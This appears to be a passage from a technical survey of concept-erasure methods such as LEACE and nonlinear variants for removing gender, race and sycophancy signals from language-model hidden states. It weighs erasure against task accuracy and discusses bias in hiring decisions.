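On the same new images, a nonlinear probe reached 0.863–0.903. A language model's own feed-forward layers might recover an attribute in the same way. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to hidden states from halfway through 13 language models. Averaged over gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a new nonlinear probe was still about 18 to 19 points more accurate than always guessing the largest group. The average for gender and safety alone was higher, because linear methods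 had already removed sycophancy.

Nonlinear methods can remove protected attributes more thoroughly, but they can also make the vectors less useful for other tasks. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that on BERT even the best earlier methods left gender or race 8 to 14 points more predictable than guessing. Their own method came close to chance, including on vectors from the aligned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but the vectors became less useful for predicting professions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this loss. On BERT, their method brought gender accuracy near chance, at about 56%, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 56–61% for Akbari and colleagues' method. On Llama-3.2-1B, the new method kept profession accuracy at about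 81%, but gender accuracy was still around 63%.

Avitan and colleagues' own method brought gender to within half a point of chance in 12 of the 13 models while lowering profession accuracy by no more than 5 points. When the allowed loss in profession accuracy was 1 point, it succeeded in only three. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best step of each run by its score on the test data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) urges caution with quadratic methods, which backfired in its experiments, and calls LEACE reliable by comparison.

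Later layers need testing because an edit at one layer changes the input to the next, and attention can bring the attribute back from tokens that the edit did not reach. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE one layer at a time, from first to last, fitting each edit on the states produced after the earlier layers have been edited. Edits fitted separately at each layer of the original model may fail because the edited model no longer produces the states they were fitted on.

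Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed one gender direction at layer 16 of an aligned vision-language model. The internal signal for four occupations that leaned female fell by about 60–90%, and the share of nurses the model called female fell from 65% to 30%. The researchers attribute the remaining 30% to gender information in other directions, tokens and layers. But the share of pilots called female also fell, from 45% to 30%. This could be noise, since there were only 20 pictures per occupation, or setting the component along the direction to zero may have pushed all answers towards "male" because zero was not the neutral point.

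Testing the edit on new cues shows whether it works beyond the examples used to build it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap even though the scenarios used to build it did not involve colleges. The choice of college can also signal prestige or region, but the fact that an edit built for race reduced the gap suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

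The final check is on the model's decisions, where a smaller gap between groups is not enough to show that the removal worked. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with those they gave when the prompt omitted race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these attributes mostly reduced the bias but made their answers less similar to the ones they gave without that information. The same comparison for Gemma-3 12B would show whether an interview rate of 67.0% or 53.5% is closer to the rate when the prompt omits the attributes.

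The operator should also measure the effect on other attributes, since *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen others. Removing random directions as a control helps show whether the editing itself damages the model. When Belrose and colleagues removed grammatical categories from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase came from losing grammatical information and not from the editing itself.

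### When the attribute should stay readable

An applicant's race has no legitimate role in most hiring decisions, so hiring is a good case for removal. Karvonen and Marks's edit also worked with realistic prompts where written instructions had failed. That advantage may not hold for other tasks or other editing methods. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), switching off individual features associated with race barely changed the models' clinical answers, while an instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced bias in four of five tasks. Removing a few features may leave most of the racial information in place, so this result is weak evidence against editing the difference between group averages.

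A general assistant has more reasons to keep the attribute, because it needs gender to choose pronouns and may need race to recognise discriminatory statements. Restoring race information reduced biased associations in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Making hidden states more alike did not make recommendations more equal in FairGap's steering test. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because an attribute can be entangled with information the task needs, and incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection.

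Sun and colleagues' result is compatible with the hiring experiment because the two concern different errors. Their model had apparently failed to detect a racial meaning, so more information about race helped. The hiring models detected the applicants' race and favoured one group, so it helped to reduce that information. An operator needs to know which error a model is making before choosing an edit.

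It may also be possible to remove only the link between the attribute and the decision, which is a better aim for a general assistant than making gender unreadable. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) describes switching off features that connect gender with professions, then checking both the bias and the model's ability to infer demographics from names. It reports less gender bias without a loss of general ability, including on a test of pronouns that contradict occupational stereotypes.

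Karvonen and Marks's edit changes the hidden states during a run but leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a single task such as hiring, the operator can therefore use the edited model to make decisions and also run the unedited model with a probe on the same applications to monitor whether interview rates differ between groups.
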